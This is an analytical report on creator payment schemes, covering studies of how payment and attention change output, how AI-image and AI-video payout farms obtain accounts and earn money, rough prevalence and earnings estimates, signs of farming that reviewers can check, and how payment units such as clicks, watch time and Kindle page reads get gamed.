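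Writers partly choose their contracts, so Wu and Zhu focused on unknown writers, who nearly always accepted a fixed price if the site offered one. Wu and Zhu treated those offers as close to random. This assumption is plausible but uncertain, because the site's editors were trying to pick promising books.

The useful result for designers of payment schemes is that authors improved what readers noticed, but only when the authors' income depended on readers. But these readers paid for each chapter. Someone who buys chapter 40 of a novel has a fairly good idea of its quality, while viewing a post in a feed involves no such decision.

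Direct payment can also increase unpaid work. A summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology describes a study of Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site that let some contributors sell tickets to live online events. Contributors who gained access to this feature wrote about 88% more free answers than non-participants, mostly to advertise their expertise before an event. They wrote about the subjects of their planned events, which spreads people across specialities instead of drawing them all to the most popular one.

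### Who responds when reviews pay

Payment can change who contributes as well as how much each person contributes. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues survey research on paid product reviews that shows this. Khern-am-nuai and colleagues (2018) found that rewards brought new reviewers to a platform while existing reviewers wrote less. Sun and colleagues (2017) found that payment discouraged well-connected reviewers and encouraged the rest. Cabral and Li (2015) found only a small increase in activity.

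A platform that counted only total reviews could therefore see growth while its most committed contributors were contributing less. Suppose 1,000 regulars each write ten reviews a month. If payment cuts that to eight and attracts 1,500 newcomers who write two each, the total rises from 10,000 to 11,000. Whether readers are better off depends on the quality of the newcomers' reviews, which the total doesn't measure.

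### Attention without money

A common objection is that people post for attention and would do so unpaid. Experiments that gave creators more attention support the claim that people post for attention.

*Paying Attention* (Srinivasan, 2023) studied Reddit, where most people are anonymous and, at the time, earned nothing for posting. Srinivasan used a thousand automated accounts to add AI-written comments to randomly chosen posts, and tracked about 90,000 people for a week. Those who received three extra comments then posted 15% more. Six extra comments had no effect on average, partly because other users more often recognised the accounts as bots and voted the comments down.

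People whose posts went viral on Reddit posted 183% more per day over the following month than similar people whose posts hadn't. On TikTok the figure was 190%, though some of those creators could also hope to earn money from their success. On Reddit, the first 20 upvotes (the site's version of likes) raised posting substantially, and the next 200 added little.

*Viewer Traffic Allocation for Small Creator Development*, by Hu, Huang and Zhang, reports a much bigger experiment that an Asian short-video platform ran in 2022. The platform randomly divided 960,401 creators with fewer than 1,000 followers into two groups and ranked one group's videos higher for two weeks. That group got more than three and a half times the exposure of the other and uploaded 5.9% more videos. Viewers liked and commented on the videos at the same rate as before. The platform also shares revenue with creators, so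 some may have uploaded more in the hope of earning money.

Hu and colleagues found a small effect for such a large increase in exposure, whereas Srinivasan found a large one for three comments. This may be because a comment is personal, or because most of the small creators weren't active to begin with. Only about a fifth uploaded anything during the experiment.

Attention is thus an alternative to money for some creators, but showing small creators to more people reduces average viewing time. In a second experiment, Hu and colleagues' platform hid half of small creators' videos from some viewers, and those viewers watched for 0.33% longer on average. The most active viewers, who liked variety, watched slightly less. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) builds a model around this trade-off, in which the same attention brings in advertising revenue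 and keeps creators producing. The model implies that when ads earn more per view, platforms have more reason to pay creators in money and to show viewers the videos that suit them best.

The objection still fails for content farms. A hobbyist may enjoy three comments from strangers, but they don't matter to somebody running 20 accounts for income. Ending payment should therefore reduce a farm's output far more than a hobbyist's, although the YouTube study suggests that hobbyists may cut back too.

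### How little likes and views reveal about quality

Most of these studies had to judge quality from what the platform recorded, and such measures can conflict sharply. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2021), an earlier draft of the ad-break study, shows that when YouTubers could add more ad breaks, the share of positive ratings on their videos fell by 4 percentage points, but views rose by at least 20% in most versions of the analysis. The videos may have got worse, or they may equally have got better while viewers used the dislike button to complain about the ads. YouTube's algorithm may also have favoured videos that carried more advertising.

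Sales can mislead in the same way. Readers on the novel site bought more of the fixed-price books after the influx of competitors, though Wu and Zhu found that the books' authors hadn't changed what they did. The site had started promoting the books more heavily because it kept all the revenue from them.

Paying for engagement can reward content that people find unpleasant. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of hiding hostile posts. One of the researchers explains in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) that 742 people installed a browser extension that randomly hid rude or disrespectful material on Facebook, X and YouTube for six weeks. When less of it was visible, people spent less time on the sites and saw fewer ads. A scheme that pays by time spent or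 ads seen would therefore have paid less for the politer feed.

Post length and picture count are no longer good measures of effort. Sun and Zhu could reasonably treat longer posts with more pictures as better in 2008, when someone had to write the text and find the images. At the batch price of 1.7 cents an image, a content farm can now match the average participant's 1,090 characters and 2.4 pictures for about 4 cents.

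### Why the results may not apply to farms

In the Sina and novel studies, payment that depended on the audience raised measured quality. The evidence on variety is mixed. Sina's bloggers moved toward popular subjects, while German YouTubers with more room for ads moved away from them. Both findings concern people who were already creating content before the change.

These studies limit their samples by design. Sun and Zhu's analysis from the announcement date leaves out anyone who started a blog after it, because such people might have come for the money. Abou El-Komboz and colleagues studied channels that already belonged to YouTube's program, and Wu and Zhu studied books already under contract. These choices make the comparisons fairer, but they also exclude accounts created to farm payouts. Sina also required each participant's real name, home address and bank details.

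Payment per view rewards careful work in proportion to the audience each item already has, so a farm also has much less incentive to improve quality. Suppose an extra hour of work doubles a video's audience. The example farm earns 50 cents from its average Short, so the hour brings in another 50 cents, and the farm would do better to spend it checking five or six more videos, or not to work it at all. A creator whose long videos average 50,000 views at $2.30 per thousand earns $115 from each, so the same hour brings in another $115.

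Reputation widens the gap between established creators and content farms, because a creator with a name and subscribers loses future income by publishing rubbish, whereas a farm loses only an account it can replace. The shift in subjects is more likely to carry over to farms, since they have no favourite topic to give up and can follow whatever earned most last week.

### How a platform could test its own scheme

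A platform can decide at random who gets paid, which outside researchers can't do. The simplest way is to accept more applicants than it has places for and randomly assign each to start now or in six months. Everyone eventually gets the payment, and the people still waiting are a fair comparison group.

*Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* (2026) describes a similar test by a short-video platform. For one week in August 2021, the platform offered users one of four reward levels, in points, for posting at least one video, to find the most cost-effective reward. Such a test can show what an additional upload costs, but any video would have earned the reward, and a week is too short to see whether people's work changes, since quality on Sina was still rising months after bloggers joined.

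To separate the effect of money from that of attention, the platform can vary both at once.

| | Usual ranking | Boosted ranking |
|---|---|---|
| **No payment** | Comparison group | Effect of attention alone |
| **Payment** | Effect of payment alone | Effect of both together |

A controlled comparison should assign people to groups by the bank account that receives the money, not by channel. Otherwise, someone with channels in several groups could move their best videos to a channel in a paid group.

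The groups in a comparison can still affect each other. If paid creators post more, they take views from unpaid ones, which makes the payment look more effective than it is. If the groups are paid from a shared pool, each group's earnings also depend on the other's. Giving each group its own pool separates their earnings, but the groups still compete for views.

The number of creators needed is larger than one might guess, because most upload little and a few upload a great deal. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, a standard rule of thumb is:

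creators per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ smallest difference worth detecting)²

In Hu and colleagues' data, the standard deviation of uploads is about six times the average. Detecting a 5% change would therefore require about 230,000 creators in each group, and detecting a 20% change about 15,000. The YouTube study had 484 channels, far too few to detect anything but a very large effect, which helps explain why its estimates are so unsteady.

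Uploads are easy to count, but to measure quality the platform can pay people to rate random samples of items without telling them which group the items came from. It needs one sample drawn from everything uploaded and another weighted by views. If a farm uploads thousands of bad videos that nobody watches, only the first sample will get worse. Creators who leave should stay in the results with zero uploads, so that their departure doesn't make the remaining group look better.

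A test among existing applicants still misses farms that would form only once the scheme was public. To detect those, the platform can announce the scheme and pay only for views from randomly chosen countries. It should choose by the viewers' country because a farm can operate from anywhere. It can then compare how many new accounts target the paid and unpaid audiences, and measure how much of the money goes to accounts that it later closes for deception. Some farms will switch from unpaid audiences to paid ones, so the platform also has to check whether farming aimed at the unpaid countries fell before it treats the whole difference as new farming.

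## How payout farms and their accounts operate

A payout farm obtains accounts, picks subjects that spread easily, makes posts in bulk, publishes them and collects the money they earn. Some operators also sell courses on how to do the same. The business is older than generative AI, which changed the production step far more than the others.

### Clickbait before generative AI

In 2016, teenagers in Macedonia ran websites full of invented American political news. Facebook's algorithms spread their posts, and Google's AdSense paid them for the ads that visitors saw. *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) cites the teenagers as an example of people who use manipulative tactics to make money. Because the income came from Google, Facebook could cut a site's traffic but could not control what Google paid for the visitors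 who still came.

Facebook's Instant Articles, which ran from 2015 to 2023, loaded articles inside the Facebook app and gave publishers a share of the advertising revenue, so a clickbait site could earn money from readers who never left Facebook. Later bonus programs paid for the posts themselves, so a farm that joined one no longer needed a website.

DiResta and Goldstein looked at several Facebook Pages (public profiles for businesses, groups and causes) that predated AI image generators. These Pages had mostly posted links to their owners' websites, but later posted more often and switched to striking AI images, perhaps because the owners thought Facebook's algorithm favoured photos.

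### Getting accounts

A farm can take over an account that already has followers. DiResta and Goldstein studied 125 Pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images, and 50 of them had changed their names, often from one on an unrelated subject. One had belonged to a touring rock band and had about 9,400 followers. On 29 December 2023 it became "Life Nature" and began posting AI images, and within ten days it had gained more than 300,000 followers. The band's booking agent said someone had hacked the Page. Other Pages in the sample had belonged to a church, a windmill seller and a horse business.

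Other farms start with new accounts. *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study by the non-profit AI Forensics, monitored 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost only AI-generated content. About two thirds dated from 2025, and 78.5% showed no sign of ever having posted anything else. One operator had at least three accounts. Another account disappeared, and its videos reappeared under a new username.

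Accounts are also for sale. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, bought ready-made advertising accounts for Meta, TikTok and YouTube. Making an account look busy also costs little. The centre spent €252 on a test campaign that brought 206,234 views, 200 likes and 17,442 fake comments. Facebook, Instagram and TikTok left most of the fake engagement the centre bought in place.

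Accounts made in bulk tend to have similar creation dates. *AI-Generated Faces in the Real World* (2024) examined nearly 15 million Twitter profile pictures and found 7,723 AI-generated faces, or 0.052%. Many of the accounts using them were created in batches shortly before the researchers collected their data. Twitter suspended accounts with AI-generated faces more often than accounts with real photographs.

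### Choosing subjects and producing in bulk

Subjects that need no expertise and little language suit a farm. Of the 125 Pages that DiResta and Goldstein studied, 43 posted AI-generated houses or cabins, 28 posted children, 19 posted wood carvings and 13 posted Jesus. The captions often asked for sympathy or praise, as in "Made it with my own hands". One Page used that caption for an image of Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, and got 209,000 reactions.

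Pages posted the images in batches. A page would publish a few dozen snow carvings, then a few dozen watermelon carvings, then plates of sushi, all in much the same style. 404 Media, a technology news site, compares the method to a brute-force attack, in which someone guesses a password by trying every combination. The farm doesn't have to know in advance what people will like, because it can see which images the ranking algorithm promotes.

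A farm can copy content that has already succeeded instead of guessing what will. PPC Land describes operators who take popular videos from Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and dub them into other languages with AI. In August 2026, Indicator found more than 150 inauthentic accounts that had posted videos stolen from a cancer patient who had over a million followers and had died that month.

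Stanusch and colleagues tracked 354 TikTok accounts for a month and counted 9,898 new posts, all from 205 of the accounts. Of those 205, 61 posted more than once a day and 11 posted about three times a day or more. The busiest, which made fake news reports, posted 374 times. Each of the example farm's accounts would post 300 times a month, more than all but the busiest account in the sample. Such a farm would therefore either stand out or have to spread its videos over many more accounts.

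Accounts that posted more drew only slightly more views. The correlation between an account's uploads and its views was 0.20, so uploads explain about 4% of the variation. None of the ten most active accounts was among the ten most viewed, which fits the lottery model. The most active account drew about 8.8 million views in total from 374 posts, while the most-viewed account drew 98 million.

Half of the ten busiest accounts sexualised women or girls, while the most-viewed accounts mostly posted animals, toddlers, cartoons and sensational stories.

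### Facebook's bonus for AI images

The best-known link between AI images and platform payments is Facebook's performance bonus, which paid invited creators for popular posts. In *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, a 404 Media investigation, Koebler (2024) traced many of the images to people in South and Southeast Asia who had learned the trade from YouTube videos and guides sold on Telegram.

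One of the teachers was Gyan Abhishek, an Indian YouTuber with 136,000 subscribers. In a Hindi video, he scrolled through a Page with 112,000 followers that posted AI-generated images of emaciated people and starving children. He stopped at an image of a man being eaten by insects and said that Indian audiences are emotional and share such pictures. The image had 700 likes, and he said it must have earned $100 because Facebook paid $100 per thousand likes, but at that rate it would have earned $70.

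He then turned to a Page that showed houses shaped like roosters and giraffes. He said most of its traffic came from the United States, so it earned more from fewer views.

Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Twisted Incentives Created Its AI Slop Era* summarises the rest of Koebler's findings. Operators in Pakistan, India, Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia made images with Microsoft's image generator and posted dozens a day, or hundreds with automated software. Some posts earned a few cents and others hundreds of dollars. On one podcast, an operator displayed an earnings page showing $431 for a picture of a train made of leaves, which is more than people there make in a month, according to the interviewer.

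The earnings page is much better evidence than Abhishek's guess because it shows what Facebook credited to a particular image. But the operator selected the page, and it doesn't show how many images earned nothing. At the 1.7-cent batch price, $431 would buy about 25,000 more images, so even a very low success rate could have been worthwhile.

Koebler also bought the guides and software and used them to fill a Page with AI images. The tools worked for posting in bulk, but Willison (2024), in a blog post on the investigation, notes that the Page was unsuccessful.

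### How far the images travelled

While Koebler's evidence is about payment, DiResta and Goldstein measured reach. The Pages they studied had a median of 81,000 followers and an average of 146,681. An AI-generated picture of a kitchen, posted by a Page formerly about cooking, drew 1.9 million reactions and 40 million views, making it one of the ten most-viewed posts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2023.

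People who didn't follow these Pages also saw such images. Recommended posts from sources a user had no connection to rose from 8% of Feed views in the second quarter of 2021 to 24% in the third quarter of 2023, so a new or renamed Page could reach strangers before it had built an audience. Many commenters seemed to think the images were real, and some congratulated an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024) found no AI label on any of the images in its own Facebook sample that October, and no clear way for users to report an image as AI-made.

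The 125 Pages can't simply be counted as payout farms, because the income that DiResta and Goldstein could observe came from sources other than creator payments. Some Pages used the first comment to link to a website full of ads, and others offered products that didn't exist or tried to get people's personal details. The researchers traced no bonus payments and interviewed no operators, so they couldn't tell what many of the Pages were for. Some may have earned money in several ways at once.

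The sample also probably underrepresents careful operators and those who posted in languages other than English. The researchers found Pages through their own feeds, repeated captions, links between Pages and user complaints, and they confirmed AI use partly by looking for mistakes such as extra hands.

Meta told DiResta and Goldstein that it had acted against inauthentic behaviour and demoted the clickbait sites. It told Koebler that it encouraged creators to use AI for "high-quality content" and took action against inauthentic engagement, whether or not AI was involved. That policy leaves a large gap because it doesn't cover engagement from real people, such as those who comforted an invented amputee.

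### What Meta has paid for since

By March 2025 Meta had invited a million creators to the trial of Facebook Content Monetization, according to Fortune (2025). The program still paid for photos, so the kind of post the farms had been making remained eligible, though Meta could refuse to pay a particular account. Cinque notes that pages' earnings are not public, so nobody outside Meta can calculate how much of the nearly $3 billion it paid in 2025 went to farms.

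Meta has since acted against some of these methods. In *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026), Meta promises more reach and money for original work and less reach for copies. RetailBoss' *Meta Is Cracking Down on Copycats and Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* reports that Meta removed more than 20 million accounts in 2025 for impersonating large creators. Since 2 December 2026, Facebook has also limited the reach of unlabelled photorealistic AI content and applied an "AI-generated Page" label, according to Spider's Web's *Mam dość papki na Facebooku. Meta wreszcie ucina zasięgi* (2026).

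In a recent case from the Philippines, a new page quickly found an audience. *Truth, a casualty in Meta’s content monetization program* (Docot, 2026), a report for the fact-checking organisation VERA Files, describes a page called PH News Now, created on 21 April 2026. It posted videos in which an AI-generated news anchor promised schoolchildren nonexistent grants of up to 10,000 pesos. VERA Files found six clips, each uploaded twice between 2 and 5 May, which together drew more than 1.5 million views.

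Docot concludes that the page's owner made money from it, but the views alone don't show that the money came from Facebook. At the Philippine rate for YouTube Shorts, 1.5 million views would earn about $35, although Facebook may pay more. The videos also told parents to register through an online form, and the parents' personal details could have been worth more than the views.

The link to Facebook's payments is stronger for five other pages. VERA Files' records show that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged them for disinformation while Meta listed their monetization as active. Two of them, Pinoy Trend and Masang Pilipino, had held that status since 2019, before AI could have made their videos. Active status means a page can earn money, but it doesn't show how much.

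### Political accounts run from abroad

In November 2025, X began showing where accounts were based. Several that posed as American turned out to be based abroad, according to 404 Media's *America’s Polarization Has Become the World's Side Hustle*. "MAGA Nadine" was in Morocco, "Ivanka News" in Nigeria and "Native American Soul" in Bangladesh. "Barron Trump News" was in Macedonia, where teenagers had run websites about American politics nine years earlier.

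404 Media blames such accounts almost entirely on the platforms' payment programs. The motive is plausible because X shares revenue with creators and American politics attracts a large audience. But a location label doesn't show whether an account had joined the revenue program, how much it earned or who controlled it. Labels can also mislead when an honest user travels or uses a VPN, a service that can make a connection appear to come from another country.

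In 2024, Sherwood News described people in Vietnam who programmed large numbers of AI bots to collect likes and a share of X's revenue. The "meme factories" that post in support of One Nation are another likely case of farming.

People often mistake payout farms' foreign accounts for state propaganda. A state that wants to influence an election will keep repeating its message even when the posts do badly, while a farm will drop any subject that stops paying. A farm can also run pages for both sides. These patterns don't prove who runs an account, because a propagandist may post popular material to build an audience, a state can collect platform payments, and a farm can sell an account to a political buyer once it has followers.

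The platform has better evidence than outside investigators because it knows whose bank account receives the money. It can also demonetize a set of accounts and see which ones stop posting. Those that continue have some other reason to post, which may be sponsorship or merchandise rather than politics.

Sales commission gives operators another reason to seek views. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found 11 TikTok accounts that had posted racist AI-generated videos and had active listings on the platform's marketplace, TikTok Shop. One video showed soldiers firing at migrants in a dinghy, and the account's owner sold phone accessories and walkie-talkies for a commission, usually of up to 20%. Ending payments per view wouldn't affect that income. In July 2026, Indicator also found dozens of accounts run from outside Germany that had reached millions of people with potentially illegal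 videos, but reach and location alone don't show whether the operators wanted money or influence.

### How much AI-made content there is

Kapwing, which sells video-editing software, has published the most quoted counts. The table lists them alongside the two studies of accounts, whose samples can't be used to estimate a share of any platform's content.

| Source and date | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
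| Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, October 2025 | First 500 YouTube Shorts shown to one new account | 104 AI-generated (21%) |
| Same report | About 15,000 channels, the top 100 trending in each country | 278 AI-only channels (1.9%) |
| Kapwing's *The TikTok AI Slop Report*, May 2026 | First 500 TikTok videos shown to one new account | 294 AI slop (59%) |
| Same report | 10,742 TikTok videos featured under popular tags in 20 categories | From 1.3% in fashion to 57.4% in children's videos |
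| Stanusch and colleagues, August–September 2025 | TikTok accounts recommended to a user who watched AI videos | 354 accounts, 9,898 posts in a month |
| DiResta and Goldstein, 2024 | Facebook Pages found by searching for AI images | 125 Pages |

Each of Kapwing's feed tests used a single account, so the 500 videos show only what the algorithm chose for one new user. Another new account in a different country or week might have received a very different mix. The tests also measure what people see before the algorithm has learned their tastes, which may differ greatly from what regular users see.

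Kapwing concluded that TikTok showed new users almost three times as much slop as YouTube, but the tests took place seven months apart and counted different things. The TikTok test included low-quality compilations with clearly AI-generated scripts and voices, even if the pictures weren't AI-generated. The YouTube report gives a separate figure of 33% for "brainrot", compulsive, nonsensical video that people can also make without AI.

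Search Engine Journal points out that Kapwing has a commercial interest in the difference between human and AI-made video. The counts are still rough evidence that AI video is common in new users' feeds, and the differences between subjects are too large to be noise. Under the tag #cartoonkids, 97 of the 100 videos were slop. So were about a third of the videos on science, health and history, compared with fewer than 2% in fitness, music and fashion. AI video seems to do best where the viewer doesn't need to believe in a particular person.

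TikTok had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, but that count is incomplete. In Stanusch and colleagues' sample, 55% of AI posts had neither a label nor any mention of AI in the description. There seems to be no comparable test for video on Facebook, where most of the evidence comes from pages that investigators found by looking for AI content.

### Why earnings estimates are rough

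The 278 YouTube channels Kapwing identified had about 63 billion views in total, and Kapwing estimated their combined advertising revenue at $117 million a year, according to Particle News. The Decoder reports that the ten highest earners accounted for $33.6 million of that. The top channel, India's Bandar Apna Dost, shows a realistic monkey in human situations. It had 2.07 billion views and estimated earnings of $4.25 million a year.

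Kapwing took these earnings estimates from Social Blade, not from YouTube's payment records. Social Blade is a website that multiplies a channel's views by a range of possible rates, and Kapwing used the midpoint of each range. The estimates work out to about $2.05 per thousand views for Bandar Apna Dost and $1.86 for the whole group, which is close to the rate for long videos and many times the rate for Shorts.

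| Rate applied to Bandar Apna Dost's 2.07 billion views | Earnings |
|---|---|
| About $2.05 per thousand, implied by Kapwing's estimate | $4.25 million |
| $0.328, Shorts watched in the United States | $679,000 |
| $0.10, the example farm's rate | $207,000 |
| $0.008, Shorts watched in India | $17,000 |

The estimate could therefore be more than 200 times too high if all the views came from Shorts watched in India. At the example farm's 10 cents, all 278 channels together would earn $6.3 million instead of $117 million. Nobody can narrow the range without knowing how many views came from Shorts, where the viewers were and which views YouTube counted. Kapwing also acknowledges that the channels may not be earning anything from their views.

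Even an accurate revenue figure would be a poor guide to the average farm, because Kapwing began with trending channels and so missed those that nobody watched. The accounts Stanusch and colleagues studied had published 43,798 posts and collected more than 4.5 billion views, about 100,000 per post. That is twenty times the example farm's average, but the researchers found the accounts because TikTok was already recommending them.

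Most of those views probably earned nothing from TikTok. The platform's Creator Rewards Program requires 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the past 30 days, in addition to the one-minute minimum. Of the 354 accounts, 129 had enough followers, 89 of those also had enough views, and 62 of those had made at least one video that was long enough. About 13% of all the posts could have earned money. The typical video lasted between 5 and 8 seconds, the usual length of a clip from an AI model.

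Some operators joined several clips together to qualify. One video told a 35-second story about a cat that rescues children who fall into a hole, then repeated it with slightly different pictures. Stanusch and colleagues estimated that 10,289 of the videos would have cost $8,100 to $25,800 to generate at the prices of the time, or $0.79 to $2.51 each. Operators who used free tools paid less, but many of the others must have lost money unless they had another source of income.

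The researchers found only 12 accounts that posted advertisements or sponsored content. Two of these had switched to promoting health supplements, and both lost most of their audience afterward, so a following built on AI clips may be hard to sell to.

### Selling the method

Operators can also earn money from people who want to become operators. Koebler found guides for sale on Fiverr and Gumroad, two online marketplaces, and Telegram channels that supplied ready-written prompts. PPC Land mentions a $17.99 course on making viral AI cat videos for TikTok. Of the accounts Stanusch and colleagues identified, 38 had advertised AI tools or courses on their profiles.

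Selling 24 copies of the cat course brings in about as much as the picture of the train did, without depending on an algorithm. This makes teachers' earnings claims unreliable, because a screenshot of a good month advertises the course. It also means farming can keep growing even when the average farm loses money. As long as some people earn $431 from one picture and others hear about it, new operators will start farms, and the sellers of courses and software will earn money from them whether or not those farms are profitable.

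The prospect of a payout is most attractive where wages are low. The Decoder cites the journalist Max Read, who says that most producers live in middle-income countries such as Ukraine, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Vietnam, where the median wage is below what YouTube might pay. Many honest creators live in those countries too and have the same incentive, so where someone lives is a poor reason to suspect them.

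### Signs a reviewer can check

Each stage of a farm's work leaves signs, and honest creators can show all of them.

| Sign | Where to look | An honest creator who might show it |
|---|---|---|
| The account changed its name and subject, then gained followers unusually fast | Name history and follower graph | A shop that rebranded and had a popular post |
| Many accounts opened together or share a bank account | Creation dates and payment details | A media company with a channel in each language |
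| The account posts many times a day, at all hours | Posting times | A newsroom, or a podcaster cutting old episodes into clips |
| Unrelated accounts use the same captions or nearly identical images | Text and image matching | Fans taking part in a meme, or volunteers in a charity campaign |
| The account claims to be from one country and posts from another | Location data and profile | An emigrant, or a reporter working abroad |
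| The subject changes abruptly after each hit | Posting history | A beginner still looking for a subject |
| Realistic AI images have no label | The posts themselves | An illustrator who misunderstood the rules |
| A video repeats the same scene with small differences | The video itself | A teacher comparing two versions |
| Most posts send viewers to a course or a website full of ads | Profile links and first comments | A cookery writer whose recipes are on a blog |
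| Many followers disappear at once | Follower graph | Someone whom bots followed without being asked |

Missing AI labels are especially weak evidence, at least on TikTok. Only 10% of the creators in Stanusch and colleagues' sample labelled all their AI posts, 29.6% labelled none, and the rest were inconsistent, so a reviewer who relied on labels would miss many AI posts.

A single sign is rarely enough to identify a farm, because honest creators usually far outnumber farms. Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants are farms, and a sign appears in 80% of farms and 10% of honest creators. Then 16 farms and 98 honest creators will show the sign, so only 14% of the accounts flagged for it are farms. If a second sign is equally good and independent of the first, about 13 farms and 10 honest creators will show both, which raises the share to 57%.

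The signs overlap. An account that posts very often will probably reuse captions too, whether it belongs to a farm or a newsroom, so finding both adds less evidence than the sums suggest. A reviewer learns more by combining signs from different stages, such as a stolen page, copied videos and a bank account that also receives money for 30 other pages. It also helps to ask the applicant for an explanation. The media company can say why it has a channel in each language, and the emigrant can say where they grew up, but the owner of "Life Nature" would struggle to explain why the page used to be a band's.

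## Choosing what to pay for, and how each measure is gamed

The unit of payment largely determines what content farms make and which shortcuts tempt honest creators. Platforms can't measure value to the audience directly, so they count an event that usually accompanies it, such as a click or a minute of viewing. A unit is weak if people can easily produce the event without providing the value.

### Impressions, clicks and replies

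An impression is one appearance of an item on someone's screen, so paying for impressions rewards reach. The easiest way to get more impressions is to post more, because a feed that tests each new item on a few people will show even the bad ones. Advertisers then pay for glances, and a creator who publishes once a week earns less than one who publishes every hour.

A click shows that someone chose the item, but people click before they have seen it. A creator paid per click therefore earns the same whether or not the item matches its headline, and a false headline takes a minute to write. False headlines waste readers' time and draw readers away from creators whose headlines are accurate. The platform can count a click only if the reader stays for, say, 30 seconds, but the click then becomes a crude measure of time.

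A reply suggests that someone cared enough to write. The easiest ways to get replies are to start a quarrel, make an obvious mistake or ask people to type "Amen". Replies are also easy to buy. The fake comments in NATO StratCom COE's test cost at most 1.4 euro cents each, even counting the views and likes as free, so creators paid 2 cents a reply could have bought fake ones at a profit. X, which has paid for engagement and changed its measure several times, has had to deal with both problems. Paying for replies hurts the people creators insult to get them, and it undervalues clear explanations that leave readers with nothing to ask.

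### Minutes watched and share completed

People tend to leave when they are bored, so time spent is a better sign of interest than a click. But Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) point out in *Clickbait vs. Quality* that a creator can hold viewers either by making better videos or by exploiting their weakness for "just one more". A simpler trick is to delay the answer the title promised. A ten-hour recording of rain can also earn money while the listener sleeps. Viewers lose time to padding, and creators who can explain something in two minutes earn less than those who take ten.

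Suppose a platform replaces the example farm's 10 cents per thousand views with 10 cents per thousand minutes. If people watch each half-minute slideshow for 15 seconds on average, revenue falls from $3,000 to $750, which leaves $150 after production costs. The farm can respond by stretching each slideshow to two minutes. The extra narration costs about 2 cents a video at batch prices, and if the longer version keeps people watching for 30 seconds, profit rises to about $765. Paying by the minute cuts the farm's income sharply but gives it a reason to pad its videos.

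The share completed is the fraction of a video that the average viewer watches. Paying for it removes the reward for padding but favours very short clips, because a six-second video is over before most people can leave. Tutorials and documentaries score poorly, since many viewers need only one part.

Multiplying minutes watched by the share completed limits both tricks. If people watch four minutes of a ten-minute video, it scores 4 × 40% = 1.6. Stretching the video to 20 minutes halves the score to 0.8 if people still watch only four minutes, and a six-second clip that everyone finishes scores only 0.1. Long videos that people consult briefly still score poorly.

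TikTok's program uses a similar combination. *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) defines play duration, one of the program's four factors, as both watch time and finish rate, without saying how it combines them. Creators also earn more if their audience spends more time watching ads. The one-minute minimum excludes the clips that are cheapest to make with AI, though Stanusch and colleagues found that some operators get past it by repeating a story.

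Search value, another factor, helps people find what they are looking for, but a farm can generate a video for each entry on TikTok's own list of popular searches. Originality works most directly against farms but is the hardest factor to judge. *TikTok Creator Rewards Program*, a guide from the social media software company Metricool, warns creators that refusals seem common and that they have 30 days to appeal.

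TikTok announced that total creator revenue had risen by more than 250% in six months compared with its old fund, according to The Blog Herald. Viewing of videos longer than a minute rose by nearly 40% over the same period. Neither figure shows what a typical creator earned or whether the videos improved.

### Kindle Unlimited, from borrows to pages

Amazon has used two units of payment in its Kindle subscription and has had to revise both. At first it paid for each borrowed book once the subscriber had read 10% of it. The Fussy Librarian's *Big changes on Kindle Unlimited royalties* describes how authors responded with serials of eight to ten parts, in which the first part might contain two chapters. The payment fell from about $2.20 a borrow to $1.40, although Amazon kept adding to the fund. *Growing Subscription Reads Drive KDP Select Payments Down* (Cader, 2014) reports that it had been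 even lower in October 2014, at $1.33.

On 1 July 2015 Amazon began paying for each page the first time a subscriber read it. Amazon said in an announcement reproduced by BroadwayWorld that authors had asked for payments that better reflected a book's length and how much of it people read. It counts "normalized" pages with standard formatting, so authors can't earn more by using large type. The rate fell from an initial 0.57 cents a page to 0.50 cents by September, according to the blog post *Kindle Unlimited KENP rate for September stays steady at $0.0050*.

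The table compares the two units, using $1.33 a borrow and half a cent a page.

| What the subscriber does | Paid per borrow | Paid per page |
|---|---|---|
| Reads 30 pages of a 300-page novel and stops | $1.33 | $0.15 |
| Finishes the novel | $1.33 | $1.50 |
| Finishes the same novel, published as ten 30-page books | $13.30 | $1.50 |
| Opens a 3,000-page bundle and jumps to the end, if Amazon counts the skipped pages | $1.33 | $15.00 |

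After the change, authors could no longer earn more by cutting a novel into ten parts, but they could earn more by adding pages. Written Word Media, which sells marketing services to authors, lists the abuses that now put an account at risk, including schemes that get readers to click through to the end of a book, bonus material that only adds pages, and the same text repeated in several books.

In early 2016 Amazon recounted the pages in Kindle Unlimited books and capped payment at 3,000 pages per title per customer. The recount cut one ordinary novel from 409 pages to 361, according to *The long and the short of the new Kindle Unlimited KENPC recount*. At the same rate per page, its author would have earned about 12% less from each complete reading. The cap still applied in September 2026, according to Vappingo's *Kindle Unlimited Page Reads* (2026), but it is loose enough that one false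 reading of a 3,000-page bundle could take more from the fund than the subscriber had paid. At half a cent a page, that reading would earn $15, while a subscription costs $11.99 a month, according to McNeal's *Kindle Unlimited is dropping the Unlimited to go Plus* (2026).

Authors can't check Amazon's page counts, because only Amazon sees what subscribers read. In September 2016, many complained of sudden drops in their counts. Cader (2016), in *As Amazon Investigates, Kindle Unlimited Page Reads Drop In September*, reports that Amazon admitted to a reporting fault affecting less than 0.2% of pages. In its next message, Amazon mentioned that it regularly monitors page reads. That would have done little to help an honest author find out whether a fraud filter had excluded pages that real subscribers had read.

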